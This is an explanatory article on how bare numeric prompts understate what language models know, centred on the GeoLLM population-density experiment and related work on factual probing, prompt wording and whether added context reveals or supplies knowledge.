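# Why bare numeric prompts understate what language models know, and how richer context changes what can be elicited

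## What it means for a model to know something it does not say

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, learn many facts from the text they train on. Whether a model states a particular fact depends on how someone asks for it. Researchers use *elicitation* to mean anything they do to get a model to show what it knows or can do, from rewording a question to training the model further. A low test score can mean either that the model lacks the knowledge or that the question failed to bring it out.

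In *GeoLLM*, Manvi, Khanna and colleagues (2023) asked OpenAI's GPT-3.5 to describe 6th Avenue in Manhattan. It produced a long paragraph on the avenue's neighborhoods, skyscrapers, street vendors and hurrying commuters. The description wrongly put Washington Square Park at the southern tip of the island, but it made clear that the area was densely populated. They then took a version of GPT-3.5 that they had trained to estimate population density on a scale from 0.0 to 9.9, and gave it the coordinates of a building on the same avenue. It estimated 5.2, when the correct value was 9.0. After they added the address and a list of nearby places, it estimated 9.0.

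Manvi and colleagues picked this case to illustrate their method, so it proves little by itself. But in their tests, the squared correlation between estimated and true densities was 0.22 when the prompt contained only coordinates and 0.73 with the whole prompt.

### From prompt to answer

The textbook *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) defines a language model as a system that predicts the next word from the words before it. In practice, the model predicts a *token*, which may be a whole word, part of a word, or a few digits. It assigns a probability to every token that could follow the text so far. In the textbook's example, after "So long and thanks for", the model gives "all" a probability of 0.44 and "the" 0.33. To produce text, the software picks one token from this distribution, adds it to the end and runs the model again. Papers often report the logarithm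 of the probability, called the *log-probability* or logprob; a token with probability 0.44 has a logprob of about −0.82.

The model calculates these probabilities using its *weights*, which are adjustable numbers, billions of them in a large model. *Pretraining* sets the weights by having the model predict the next token across an enormous body of text and adjusting the weights to improve its predictions. Facts get into the weights as a by-product, because a model cannot reliably finish the sentence "The author of 'A Room of One's Own' is" unless its weights connect the book with Virginia Woolf. *Latent knowledge* is information held in the weights, whether or not a given query brings it out.

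A *prompt* is the text a user supplies. Models answer questions because, in the training text, answers tend to follow questions. A *zero-shot* prompt contains no worked examples and a *few-shot* prompt contains a few. Jurafsky and Martin think the main benefit of examples is to show the task and the output format, since even examples with wrong answers can improve results. Prompts don't change a model's weights, so if a model gets a fact wrong under one prompt and right under another, it had the same information stored both times, and the difference comes from the prompt (random variation in sampling aside). Either the second prompt helped the model make better use of its stored information or it supplied new information, and most disputes about latent knowledge are about which of these happened.

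*Fine-tuning* does change the weights, by training the model further on examples of a particular task, such as the prompts paired with population densities that Manvi and colleagues used. A fine-tuned model's score is harder to interpret because the examples may have taught the model new facts as well as the form of the task.

The model turns the prompt into probabilities through a stack of layers. Each layer produces a long list of numbers, the *hidden state*, that represents the text read so far. Users don't see hidden states, but a researcher with access to the weights can record them and train a simple classifier on them. Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues did this in *Inside-Out* (2025) to predict whether a proposed answer was correct.

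### Numbers in, numbers out

A *bare numeric prompt* is a query made of numbers with little or no other context. In one form, only numbers identify the subject, such as 40.76208, −73.98042 for a building on 6th Avenue. In the other, the model must answer with only a number, such as "9.0". The coordinates prompt in the Manhattan example had both features.

Coordinates in a prompt and numbers in an answer cause different problems. When coordinates identify the subject, the model has to connect the digits with a place before it can use any information it has about that place, and Manvi and colleagues observe that models are poor at working out where coordinates lie. When the answer must be a number, the model may have the right place and plenty of relevant information, but it still has to turn facts about skyscrapers and commuters into a position on a scale, which it writes as three tokens: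 "9", "." and "0". In the Manhattan case, the first problem seems to have caused the error, since the model gave the right number on the same scale when the prompt was richer. However, that model had practiced on the scale during fine-tuning, which a model answering zero-shot would not have done.

Between input and output there is a further step, and a fact can go missing at any of the three:

1. *Identifying the subject.* The model has to connect the query with the right place, person or thing.
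2. *Recalling the fact.* The weights may hold the fact (researchers then say that the model *encodes* it) and the query may still fail to bring it out.
3. *Expressing it as a number.* The model has to convert what it has recalled into the right digits.

If the weights hold a fact, the chance of a correct answer, leaving lucky guesses aside, is p₁ × p₂ × p₃, where each factor is the chance of success at one step given success at the steps before it. If each is 0.8, the product is about 0.51, and a tester who saw only the final answers might conclude that the model lacked half the facts when it held all of them. The three steps are a way to organize the evidence, and the calculation inside a model may not run through them in order.

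### Why one prompt gives only a lower bound

Work on the second step began in earnest in 2019, when Petroni, Rocktäschel and colleagues queried language models as if they were databases in *Language Models as Knowledge Bases?*. Their strongest model was BERT, a *masked* language model, which fills in a blank using the words on both sides of it. They wrote each fact as a subject, a relation and an object (Dante, born in, Florence), composed one sentence template for each relation, and blanked out the object. By their definition, the model knew a fact if it could predict the missing word. The largest part of their LAMA benchmark covered 41 relations and about 34,000 facts. On this part, the larger version of BERT ranked the right word first 32.3% of the time and in its top ten about 60% of the time.

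Petroni and colleagues found that their choice of templates affected the score, and concluded that it was a lower bound on what the model knew. They compared this to a database that stores a relation under the name "works-For". A user who asks for "is-working-for" gets nothing back, so the database would score zero on facts it contains.

Let K be the share of facts that the model holds and A(t) the share it gets right with template t. If the model gets a fact right only when it holds that fact, then K ≥ A(t) for every template, so K is at least the best score anyone has found. A failure under one template is weak evidence that the model lacks the fact, because another template might succeed.

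Jiang, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *How Can We Know What Language Models Know?*, tried to raise the bound. They reasoned that a model might have learned Barack Obama's birthplace from a sentence beginning "The birth place of Barack Obama is", and still fail to fill the blank in "Barack Obama was born in". They collected alternative wordings by mining Wikipedia for sentences that contained both the subject and the object of a known fact, and by translating existing templates into German and back. They used a separate set of facts to pick the best wordings and to weight them in combination. The table gives the accuracy they report on LAMA for the two sizes of BERT.

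| Way of asking | BERT-base | BERT-large |
|---|---|---|
| No model: always guess the relation's most common answer | 22.0% | 22.0% |
| One hand-written template per relation | 31.1% | 32.3% |
| Best single template per relation | 34.1% | 39.4% |
| Weighted combination of templates | 39.6% | 43.9% |
| Right under at least one template | 52.6% | 56.1% |

Small changes in a prompt's wording can change whether a model answers correctly. Replacing "plays in" with "plays at" in a template about athletes' positions raised accuracy on that relation by 23.2 percentage points. Given "DirectX is developed by", BERT ranked Intel first, with a probability of about 0.35, and the correct answer, Microsoft, second, with about 0.11. Given "DirectX is created by", the same model with the same weights ranked Microsoft first, barely ahead of Intel. A test that used only the first wording would have shown BERT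 as not knowing who made DirectX.

The last row of the table counts a fact as known if any of about forty wordings produced it, so some hits will be luck. But *What Matters in Memorizing and Recalling Facts?* (2024) tested both BERT-style models and newer text-generating ones with many wordings per fact, and likewise found that models hold more than even the best template reveals. It also found that instruction tuning, the fine-tuning that makes a model follow requests, made factual recall worse. A gap remained in early 2026, when *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues) estimated that GPT-5 and Gemini 3 encode 95–98% of the facts in its test but cannot recall 25–33% without first generating intermediate reasoning.

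Gekhman and colleagues point out that a single answer can be unreliable because of how tokens are picked, not only because of how the question is worded. Software that always picks the most likely next token can produce a complete answer with a lower probability under the model than the correct one. One right answer also doesn't establish full knowledge, since the model may give a high score to "NYC" as the location of the Empire State Building but a low score to "New York City". The researchers therefore measure knowledge by how reliably a model scores correct answers above plausible wrong ones.

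### How a prompt can give the answer away

The lower-bound argument assumes that a model gets a fact right only if it holds the fact, which is false often enough to matter. In one of Petroni and colleagues' examples, BERT filled the blank after "Francesco Bartolomeo Conti was born in" with Rome, then Florence (the correct answer), then Naples, Milan and Bologna, and gave the first three almost equal probabilities. This looks at least as much like a guess from an Italian name as like a near miss by a model that knows the composer's birthplace. The 60% figure for the top ten must include many such cases.

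Zhong, Friedman and Chen (2021), in *Factual Probing Is [MASK]*, tested the assumption. Instead of limiting prompts to words, they let an optimizer search for the numerical inputs that worked best on a set of training facts. Accuracy on LAMA rose to 48.6%, against 42.2% for the best earlier method. To check whether BERT really held that many more facts, they trained a simple word-counting classifier on the training facts alone, without access to BERT. It got 24.6% of the test right. It had learned, for instance, that an organization with "football" in its name is probably a member of FIFA. They also ran their optimizer on a network with random weights, which holds no facts, and it still found prompts that produced some correct answers.

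To see how much of the gain survived, they set aside every test fact that models fitted to the training facts alone could predict. Switching from hand-written to optimized prompts raised accuracy from 41.5% to 75.6% on those easy facts, but only from 24.3% to 33.0% on the remaining, harder facts. Better prompts therefore probably do recover knowledge that BERT already had, but much less of it than the headline scores suggest. The researchers warn that some of the hard facts might also be predictable in ways they had not found.

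In *Knowledgeable or Educated Guess?*, Cao, Lin and colleagues (2021) tested prompts for the city where a person worked. The template "x used to work in y" scored 11%, while "x was born in y" scored 40%, even though it asks about something else. They argue that the second template did better because the cities it tends to elicit, whoever the subject is, happen to match the common answers in the test. When they built a new test in which every answer was equally frequent, accuracy with the hand-written templates fell from 30.4% to 16.5%.

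They also tried adding a retrieved passage before the question, which is closer to adding an address to a pair of coordinates. Accuracy rose by 29.3 points when the passage contained the answer and fell by 2.1 points when it did not. Deleting the answer from the passages removed only about half of the overall gain, and the rest came mostly from passages where BERT could work out the deleted word from the remaining text. These results are for one older kind of model, and the effects may differ in size for current models, but the same difficulty applies because a prompt can supply an answer without stating it.

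The address in the 6th Avenue prompt includes "Manhattan" and "City of New York" but no population figure. The fine-tuning examples had paired addresses with densities. GPT-3.5 may have answered 9.0 from what it learned about Manhattan in pretraining or from a pattern in those examples, and the answer alone is not enough to tell which.

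## The experiment with map coordinates

Researchers often estimate population or poverty from satellite images, which are free and cover the whole world but miss much that can't be seen from space. In October 2023, Manvi and colleagues introduced GeoLLM, a method that uses language models as another source, since these models learn from huge amounts of text about places. Given 10,000 training examples, GPT-3.5 estimated household wealth in Africa with an r² of 0.72, compared with 0.56 to 0.71 for earlier satellite methods. Manvi and colleagues also measured how much each part of the prompt contributed, which became the founding experiment on querying models with coordinates.

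The main models in the experiment are now old. They were GPT-3.5, the 7-billion-weight version of Meta's Llama 2, and RoBERTa, a relative of BERT with 125 million weights. OpenAI's *Deprecations* page lists a shutdown date of September 13, 2024, for the version of GPT-3.5 used in the experiment, and October 23, 2026, for the last GPT-3.5 Turbo models and their fine-tuned versions. The comparison between prompts is still informative because it holds the model fixed, but the size of the gap may differ in current models.

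### The bare prompt and the full prompt

The bare prompt consisted of the coordinates, the name of the quantity to estimate, and a scale. The full prompt added an address and a list of nearby places. The table lists the parts of the full prompt in order, using the building on 6th Avenue as the example.

| Part | Content | 6th Avenue |
|---|---|---|
| Coordinates | Latitude and longitude, to five decimal places | 40.76208, −73.98042 |
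| Address | Place names, from the neighborhood or building up to the country | Calyon Building, 6th Avenue, and so on up to United States |
| Nearby places | The ten nearest named places within 100 km, with distance and direction | Theater District, 0.6 km south-west; Columbus Circle, 0.7 km north; eight more |
| Task and scale | The quantity and the range of possible answers | Population density, 0.0 to 9.9 |

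Manvi and colleagues took the address and the nearby places from OpenStreetMap, a free online map. They found Google's map data better but too expensive. They got the address by *reverse geocoding*, in which software looks up a pair of coordinates on a map and returns the names of the places around it. Anyone with the coordinates and a map could therefore work out everything that the full prompt added.

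They also varied the task description. Naming the quantity helped, but adding more specific information, such as the dataset's name, generally did not.

### What the scale measures

The true densities came from WorldPop, a research group that publishes population counts for the whole world in cells about 1 km wide. Most of these cells have few inhabitants, so the experimenters weighted their sample toward populated places. They ranked these places by density and divided the ranking into 100 equal groups, or *bins*, labeled from 0.0 to 9.9. A label of 9.0 means that a place is denser than about 90% of the sample. The model gives a place's label instead of its number of people per square kilometer. A scale with 100 steps worked better than one from 1 to 5.

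Five decimal places of latitude specify a point to within about a meter, but the true value describes a much larger area around it. Manvi and colleagues describe it as an average over 25 square kilometers. *Seeing Is Locating* (Wongso, Muhammad and colleagues, 2026), which followed the same procedure to build a newer test, describes a window of 25 by 25 map cells, about 25 km on each side. On either description, a model could do well without resolving the last few digits, but it would have to get within a few kilometers, or perhaps ten or so, of the right spot.

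### Training and testing

The researchers fine-tuned each model on 100, 1,000 or 10,000 places, each presented as a prompt with its correct label. For GPT-3.5 they used OpenAI's fine-tuning service, which cost about $0.67, $5 and $33 for the three sizes. For Llama 2 they froze the original weights and trained 33 million additional ones. GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 wrote their estimates as text, one token at a time. RoBERTa produced a single continuous number, which the researchers rounded to the nearest label.

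Each model then estimated values for 2,000 places outside its training data. The score is the squared Pearson correlation between the estimates x and the true labels y:

r² = [Σ(x − x̄)(y − ȳ)]² / [Σ(x − x̄)² · Σ(y − ȳ)²]

Here x̄ and ȳ are the averages. A score of 0 means the estimates have no linear relationship with the true values, and 1 means the two lie exactly on a straight line when plotted against each other. Because r² ignores constant offsets and differences in scale, a model could score well even if all its estimates were too low. The researchers also reported average errors, which put the models in the same order.

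GPT-3.5 answered the bare prompt for 6th Avenue with 5.2, which is close to the middle of the scale. Guessing near the middle keeps the average error low when a model doesn't know the location, so the answer is consistent with a guess, though it doesn't prove that the model was guessing.

The full prompt, which raised the answer to the correct 9.0, listed ten places within 1.4 km. In another of the researchers' examples, near the Nigerian town of Manchok, the fifth-nearest place was 15.2 km away. The distances to nearby places are therefore a clue to density in themselves, but conventional statistical models trained on the same information did much worse than GPT-3.5.

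The improvement also appeared outside Manhattan. With the full prompt and 1,000 training examples, GPT-3.5 had an average error of 1.13 points, compared with the error of about 2.5 points that always answering with the middle of the scale would give.

### Taking the prompt apart

An *ablation* removes parts of a system to see what each contributes. Manvi and colleagues ran one on the prompt, using the population density task and 1,000 training examples. The table gives r² for each version of the prompt.

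| How the prompt described the place | GPT-3.5 | Llama 2 | RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coordinates alone | 0.22 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Address alone | 0.57 | 0.48 | 0.28 |
| Address and coordinates | 0.58 | 0.47 | 0.28 |
| Nearby places alone | 0.65 | 0.51 | 0.38 |
| Nearby places and coordinates | 0.68 | 0.51 | 0.38 |
| Address and nearby places | 0.72 | 0.63 | 0.36 |
| All three (the whole prompt) | 0.73 | 0.63 | 0.41 |

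Dropping the coordinates barely lowered GPT-3.5's score and did not lower Llama 2's. The other rows also show small effects. Adding coordinates to the address alone raised GPT-3.5's score from 0.57 to 0.58, and adding them to the nearby places alone raised it from 0.65 to 0.68. For Llama 2, the same additions changed the score by −0.01 and 0.00. Manvi and colleagues read the table as suggesting that every part of the prompt helps, but it is hard to tell whether the coordinates do. With 2,000 test places, an r² of 0.73 has a sampling error of roughly ±0.02, so a difference of 0.01 could easily be chance. The clearest sign of a benefit is RoBERTa's rise from 0.36 to 0.41 when coordinates were added to the other two parts.

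The list of nearby places mattered most. Removing it lowered GPT-3.5's score by 0.15, three times as much as removing the address. But each was useful without the other, and the address alone gave a score of 0.57, more than twice the score from coordinates alone. Much of what the address and the list contribute overlaps, since both indicate roughly where the point is. The address gives the named areas that contain the point, and the list adds finer detail about the surroundings, including how closely the named places are packed.

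Coordinates can provide considerable information about density. In this experiment they were enough to produce the whole prompt, since the researchers used them to look up the address and the nearby places. The models lacked a good way to get from the digits to the place. Once the mapping software had done that step, the models could use whatever they had learned about Manhattan or Manchok.

RoBERTa produces a continuous value directly, so it never has to write a number digit by digit. It still scored 0.00 from coordinates alone and 0.28 from an address alone. For this model at least, the problem was therefore with the numbers in the prompt rather than with writing a number as the answer.

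GPT-3.5's r² of 0.22 is low but not zero. Manvi and colleagues suggest that it can access its knowledge more effectively than the smaller models can. Some of the score might also come from the training examples, because a model could estimate a place's density from the labels of training places with similar coordinates. That probably doesn't explain the whole score, because averaging the labels of the five nearest training places gave an r² of only 0.11.

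The researchers summarize the improvement from 0.22 to 0.73 as a factor of 3.3, but the factor depends on the measure. The unsquared correlations are about 0.47 and 0.85, a factor of 1.8. The difference is large either way, and far outside the sampling error.

### Why training on the task did not repair the query

Before the model scored 0.22, Manvi and colleagues had fine-tuned it on 1,000 pairs of coordinates labeled with the correct population density. This makes several simple explanations for its poor score unlikely. Without fine-tuning, a model might misinterpret "population density", fail to interpret 9.0 as the top tenth of a ranking, or answer with a paragraph instead of a number. Fine-tuning on 1,000 examples should have mostly removed these problems, and with the full prompt the same number of examples was enough for an r² of 0.73.

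The effect of more training data points the same way. These are the scores on population density with the whole prompt:

| Training examples | GPT-3.5 | Llama 2 | RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.61 | 0.43 | 0.00 |
| 1,000 | 0.73 | 0.63 | 0.41 |
| 10,000 | 0.78 | 0.73 | 0.60 |

The full prompt described the place better than coordinates alone. With it, GPT-3.5 did far better after 100 examples (0.61) than after 1,000 examples of coordinates alone (0.22).

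Practice helps so little here because a model could not have learned the map from the labels alone. The Earth has about 149 million square kilometers of land, so if 1,000 training places were spread evenly over it, neighboring ones would be nearly 400 km apart. The real sample was denser in populated regions, but population density can change completely within 20 km. To do well, a model would have had to learn a general way of translating digits into places it already knew about, and apply it to new digits. GPT-3.5 seems to have managed this only slightly, and the other two models not at all.

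The table also suggests that fine-tuning did different things for different models. GPT-3.5 was most of the way to its best score after 100 examples, as expected if it already had most of the relevant knowledge and mainly needed to learn the task and the scale. RoBERTa had made no progress after 100 examples and was still improving quickly between 1,000 and 10,000, so more of its final score probably came from patterns in the fine-tuning examples. The learning curves don't show how much of each score came from pretraining, but they make it unlikely that GPT-3.5 learned everything from the examples.

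### Ten examples in the prompt

Few-shot prompting avoids the worry that fine-tuning taught a model new facts. Manvi and colleagues compared the two methods. For each test place, they put the ten nearest training places in the prompt with their correct labels. They also told the model to act as a knowledgeable geographer and complete the series with an estimate. Including ten long examples in every prompt was expensive, especially with GPT-4, so they tested only 200 places and scored the fine-tuned GPT-3.5 again on the same 200.

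| Task | GPT-3.5, ten examples | GPT-4, ten examples | GPT-3.5, fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Population density, worldwide | 0.53 | 0.63 | 0.80 |
| Household wealth, developing countries | 0.62 | 0.65 | 0.78 |
| Population, US ZIP codes | 0.39 | 0.49 | 0.73 |
| Home values, US ZIP codes | 0.55 | 0.79 | 0.86 |

The fine-tuned model, which had 10,000 examples for each of the two international tasks and 1,000 for each of the two American ones, outperformed the others on every task. With 200 test places, the sampling error on some of these scores is as much as ±0.1, so GPT-4's lead over GPT-3.5 on any one task could be due to chance, except on home values, where the lead is large. GPT-4's lead on all four tasks is stronger evidence of a real difference. Both models received the same ten examples, so GPT-4 must have either known more about the places or made better use of what it was given.

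The few-shot scores don't cleanly measure what GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 already knew, because the examples were the ten nearest places. Besides showing the task and the format, these examples gave the correct labels for the surrounding area, which are a fair guide to the answer on their own (averaging the five nearest labels gave 0.36 on the full test set).

Ten neighbors also show the model little of the scale. If all of them are in rural Kansas, their labels probably cover a narrow range, so the model learns little about what would count as a 9.0. Fine-tuning on thousands of places exposes it to the whole ranking, from near-empty land to the centers of the largest cities. This may be why GPT-3.5 did so much worse without fine-tuning, but Manvi and colleagues did not test that explanation. They could have tested it by choosing the ten examples at random, which would have shown the model more of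 the scale but fewer labels from nearby places.

They expected that fine-tuning GPT-4 would produce better results still, but did not try it.

### Whether newer models have the same problem

Wongso and colleagues repeated the comparison on eight models from 2026, without fine-tuning or examples. Six were *decision models*, which assign a probability to each of a fixed set of labels instead of writing text. The other two were the general-purpose language models from which some of the six were made. The researchers used 2,000 places that the GeoLLM group had released with a later study of zero-shot ratings. They asked for each rating with the coordinates alone, the address alone, and the full GeoLLM prompt. Each estimate was the average of the 100 labels, weighted by the probability the model gave to each label. The scores are Spearman's ρ, the correlation between the rankings of the estimates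 and the true values.

| Population density | Coordinates | Address | Full prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven of the models | 0.31–0.40 | 0.74–0.80 | 0.72–0.83 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 0.70 | 0.80 | 0.83 |

Seven of the eight models still had a large gap. Squaring ρ allows a rough comparison with GeoLLM's results. The 0.35 becomes 0.12, and the 0.77 becomes 0.59, close to the 0.57 that GPT-3.5 reached from the address alone. These models had no training examples to learn from, so GeoLLM's fine-tuning can't be the only reason that place names helped.

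The list of nearby places helped much less here than in the original experiment. Adding it to the address never raised the score by more than 0.05, and it slightly lowered one model's score. Perhaps GPT-3.5 learned during fine-tuning to treat the distances between places as a sign of density, a connection that a model given no examples would have to infer.

Coordinates were far more useful for some other quantities, such as average temperature, for which all eight models scored between 0.81 and 0.88 from coordinates alone. Wongso and colleagues point out that temperature changes gradually, while population can differ sharply between a city and the countryside next to it. A model that knew only the approximate region could therefore do well on temperature but badly on density.

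Other tests suggest that models get an approximate location from coordinates. *GPSBench* (Truong, Lau and Qi, 2026) reports that fourteen models were good at finding the right country but poor at finding the city, and the best named the right city only 23% of the time. Wrong answers were often better-known cities in the same country or region. An online post, *how does a blind model see the earth*, maps the answers many models gave when asked whether points on a grid were land or water. The larger models produced recognizable continents. The smallest answered "land" for every point, and some mid-sized models produced smooth blobs roughly where the continents should be.

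An approximate location is of little use for telling apart neighborhoods in the same city. Nguyen and Lin (2026), in *Is Your Neighborhood Safe?*, had seven models rate how safe it was to walk at night in 186 neighborhoods of Chicago and Los Angeles, on a scale from 1 to 10. The prompt always named the city and identified the neighborhood by its coordinates, its name or both. With coordinates alone, most models gave nearly the same rating everywhere. With names, the ratings varied much more and tended to be lower where recorded violent crime was higher. Adding coordinates to a name hardly changed the order of the ratings, much as in GeoLLM.

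A richer prompt can make a model's answers more prejudiced as well as more accurate. The names led all seven models to give lower ratings to Los Angeles neighborhoods with a larger share of Hispanic residents, even after Nguyen and Lin controlled for crime and income.

The gap seems to be closing for some models. In Nguyen and Lin's test, GPT-4o's ratings varied about half as much with coordinates as with names, although variation alone doesn't show that the ratings were right. GPT-6 Luna's score of 0.70 is stronger evidence because it measures agreement with the true densities. Wongso and colleagues checked whether GPT-6 Luna had memorized the published test places by asking it to pick the original description of a place from among slightly altered copies. It did no better on published descriptions than on new ones they wrote, so memorized descriptions probably don't explain its score. They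 did not find out what GPT-6 Luna does differently.

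## Whether the added context reveals knowledge or supplies it

GPT-3.5's r² rose from 0.22 with coordinates to 0.73 with the full prompt. This suggests that the place names let the model use what it already knew, but the address and list of neighbors also gave it new information. A point with ten named places within 1.4 km is probably in a city, and a model can infer that without recognizing any of the names. A model fine-tuned on 1,000 labeled places can also learn that places in some countries tend to have higher labels. The better score could therefore come mostly from the prompt and the examples rather than from latent knowledge.

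One way to test this is to give the same prompts and the same labeled examples to a learner that has had no pretraining. If the context supplies the answer, this learner should do about as well as the language model. If the context works by revealing knowledge, the learner should do much worse, because it has none to reveal. In symbols:

contribution of pretraining ≈ r²(pretrained model) − r²(learner without pretraining)

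This difference overstates what the model knew if the learner uses the prompt poorly, since a better learner would have got more out of it. The difference is too small if the prompt contains the same information as the model's weights. The learner can then match the model from the prompt alone, so a tie doesn't show that the model lacked the knowledge.

### GeoLLM's baselines

Manvi and colleagues compared their language models with several simpler methods, or *baselines*. The table shows r² for two of their nine tasks. The second task is predicting the average body mass index (BMI) of women in communities across developing countries.

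| Method | What it uses | Population density, 1,000 examples | Women's BMI, 10,000 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest neighbors | Labels of the five closest training places | 0.11 | 0.58 |
| XGBoost | Coordinates, distances and directions | 0.32 | 0.59 |
| XGBoost with text features | The same, plus the address and place names | 0.34 | 0.59 |
| MLP-BERT | The same, with BERT processing the names | 0.42 | 0.54 |
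| GPT-2 | The whole prompt, as text | 0.18 | 0.37 |
| GPT-3.5 | The whole prompt, as text | 0.73 | 0.63 |

Averaging the five nearest labels controls for location by showing how well a method can do just because nearby places are alike. XGBoost, which combines many small decision trees, also controls for how close together the named places are. Its score of 0.32 confirms that the distances in the prompt help predict density.

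The version with text features adds the names. It uses fastText, which turns words into lists of numbers and here learned only from the addresses and place names in the dataset. If "City of New York" appeared with high labels in the training examples, this version could learn the connection. It comes closest to the learner in the formula because it gets all the information in the prompt and has no pretraining. GPT-3.5 beat it by 0.39 on population density.

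The other two baselines are harder to interpret. MLP-BERT passes the names through BERT, which was itself pretrained, so its lead of 0.08 over the fastText version might reflect some knowledge of places. GPT-2, an early language model with 124 million weights, had both pretraining and the whole prompt but still did worse than XGBoost, so it evidently used the prompt poorly. If GPT-2 had been the only baseline, GPT-3.5's lead of 0.55 over it would have greatly exaggerated the role of stored knowledge.

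In the previous section's ablation, RoBERTa rose from 0.00 with coordinates to 0.41 with the full prompt. MLP-BERT reached 0.42, and XGBoost with text features reached 0.34 with no pretraining, so the prompt and examples could have supplied most of RoBERTa's improvement rather than revealed hidden knowledge. They could also account for GPT-3.5's rise from 0.22 to somewhere around 0.34 or 0.42, but its remaining rise to 0.73 is much harder to explain without pretraining.

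Manvi and colleagues argue that a pretrained model can beat the prompt-based baselines only by using the knowledge in its weights. That is true if "knowledge" includes everything a model learns in pretraining. A model might have learned that Midtown Manhattan is crowded. Or it might have learned nothing about Midtown, only that theater and garment districts are usually in the middle of large cities. XGBoost has to learn what such words imply from 1,000 examples. GPT-3.5's lead therefore comes from facts about particular places, a general understanding of language and geography, and perhaps a better ability to learn from examples.

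Manvi and colleagues address the possibility that the better models did better only because fine-tuning adjusted more of their weights. Fine-tuning adjusted 33 million weights in Llama 2 and all 125 million in RoBERTa, yet Llama 2 did better on every task. This suggests that Llama 2's advantage was in its frozen weights, but it doesn't show whether that advantage consisted of facts or general understanding.

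The size of the average advantage also depends on the baseline. Across the nine tasks with 1,000 examples, GPT-3.5's mean r² was 0.68. Manvi and colleagues report a 70% improvement over the baselines, which matches the improvement over XGBoost without text, whose mean r² was 0.40. Against the best prompt-based baseline on each task, including MLP-BERT, the improvement is a little over 50%.

### Why the margin shrinks with more examples

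On women's BMI with 10,000 examples, GPT-3.5 was barely ahead, with an r² of 0.63, compared with 0.59 for both versions of XGBoost and 0.58 for the nearest neighbors alone. Its average error was 0.37 points on the 9.9-point scale, compared with 0.39 for each of the other three methods. Almost everything that any method predicted was therefore available from the labels of nearby communities.

A similar change appears within the population density task. The table compares GPT-3.5 with the best method that had no pretraining and used only the prompts and their labels. It leaves out a method based on satellite images of nighttime lights, which scored 0.54, 0.62 and 0.68, because those images contain information that isn't in the prompt.

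| Training examples | GPT-3.5 | Best prompt-based method without pretraining | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.61 | 0.19 | 0.42 |
| 1,000 | 0.73 | 0.34 | 0.39 |
| 10,000 | 0.78 | 0.53 | 0.25 |

Manvi and colleagues point out that with more examples, the training places lie closer to the test places. With ten times as many places in the same area, the nearest one is about three times closer, because the typical distance falls with the square root of the number of places. The score from averaging neighbors rose from 0.02 to 0.11 to 0.36 across the three rows. XGBoost also had more chances to learn what the words in an address imply. GPT-3.5 gained less because it started much nearer to its best score.

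The small margin on BMI is therefore weak evidence against latent knowledge. GPT-3.5 may have had considerable knowledge of regional nutrition, but nearby labels could have supplied much the same information. The survey also randomly shifts its coordinates by up to 2 km in towns and 10 km in the countryside to protect participants' privacy. This probably lowers every method's score and leaves less room for a difference between them.

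The margin is most informative when examples are few and the quantity changes sharply over short distances. Home values in US ZIP codes are another such case. With 100 examples, GPT-3.5 scored 0.74 and the best baseline 0.40. But with few examples, a model that merely learns faster also gets a larger margin.

### Estimates without training examples

Zero-shot prompts remove part of the objection because they give the model no labels to learn a pattern from. In the tests by Wongso and colleagues, an address still produced far better density rankings than coordinates did. They found no sign that GPT-6 Luna had memorized the descriptions, but they didn't check whether it had memorized the density figures.

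A prompt without training examples can still contain strong clues. In *Enhancing the Socioeconomic Understanding of Foundation Models with Urban Mobility*, Guo, Li and colleagues (2026) asked three models to rate income, population density and crime in small census areas of Boston, Chicago and New York. The shorter prompt gave the city, the coordinates, the number of businesses and other recorded places in the area, eight of those places as examples, and a breakdown by category. The longer prompt added a summary of phone-location data, including how many trips residents made, what kinds of places they visited, and how many visitors came from elsewhere.

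The table shows Spearman's ρ for GPT-5.4, the strongest of the three models overall. The last column is for ridge regression, a simple linear method that the researchers trained on true values from the same city, using text descriptions of the places in each area.

| Quantity and city | Places only | Places and trips | Trained regression on places |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income, Boston | 0.36 | 0.42 | 0.43 |
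| Income, Chicago | 0.54 | 0.56 | 0.52 |
| Income, New York | 0.41 | 0.47 | 0.47 |
| Density, Boston | 0.77 | 0.76 | 0.74 |
| Density, Chicago | 0.64 | 0.64 | 0.59 |
| Density, New York | 0.58 | 0.60 | 0.57 |

The trip data improved results on income in eight of the nine combinations of model and city, by 0.035 on average. The average gain on density was under 0.01, and results on crime got slightly worse. Guo and colleagues present movement data as a way to elicit what models can do, but here it mainly supplies new information. A model's training data is unlikely to include the fact that residents of a particular census area made 234,784 trips to other neighborhoods. The model contributes a general idea of how such a pattern relates to income.

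It is harder to tell whether the list of places reveals knowledge or supplies it. The regression shows that descriptions of the places contain enough information to rank areas by density about as well as GPT-5.4 did. GPT-5.4 matched the regression without seeing any true values, which suggests that it had already learned which kinds of places tend to be in crowded neighborhoods. The comparison is loose, though, because the regression used text features from another pretrained model and drew on every place in the area instead of eight examples. The researchers also didn't test a prompt with only the city and the coordinates, which would have shown how well GPT-5.4 could rank the areas without the list.

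### Context that describes a place without naming it

The prompts in *Do LLMs Know Your Neighborhood?* (Abrar, Awasthi and colleagues, 2026) named the metropolitan area and gave a profile of the neighborhood, including its income, racial composition, density and access to public transport, but left out the neighborhood's name and coordinates. Each figure came with its percentile within the metropolitan area. The models had to classify residents into the bottom, middle or top third on one of eight measures of movement, such as total distance traveled or how spread out the places they visited were. The true values came from phone-location data for 8,756 neighborhoods in and around Atlanta, Los Angeles, Miami and San Francisco.

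The researchers also trained standard classifiers on the same profiles and tested all the models on neighborhoods outside the training data. The best classifiers for each measure and area averaged 58.0% accuracy and the best language models 43.5%, compared with 33.3% for guessing. The language models' improvement over guessing was thus about 40% of the classifiers' improvement. For the variety of routes people took, the best language models scored 34.2%, almost the same as guessing, while the best classifiers scored 48.0%.

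Here the classifiers without pretraining outperformed the language models, whereas in GeoLLM the pretrained model did better. The result shows that the profiles contained a lot of information that the language models failed to use. But the classifiers had thousands of labeled neighborhoods to learn from and the language models had none, so pretraining may still be useful for this task.

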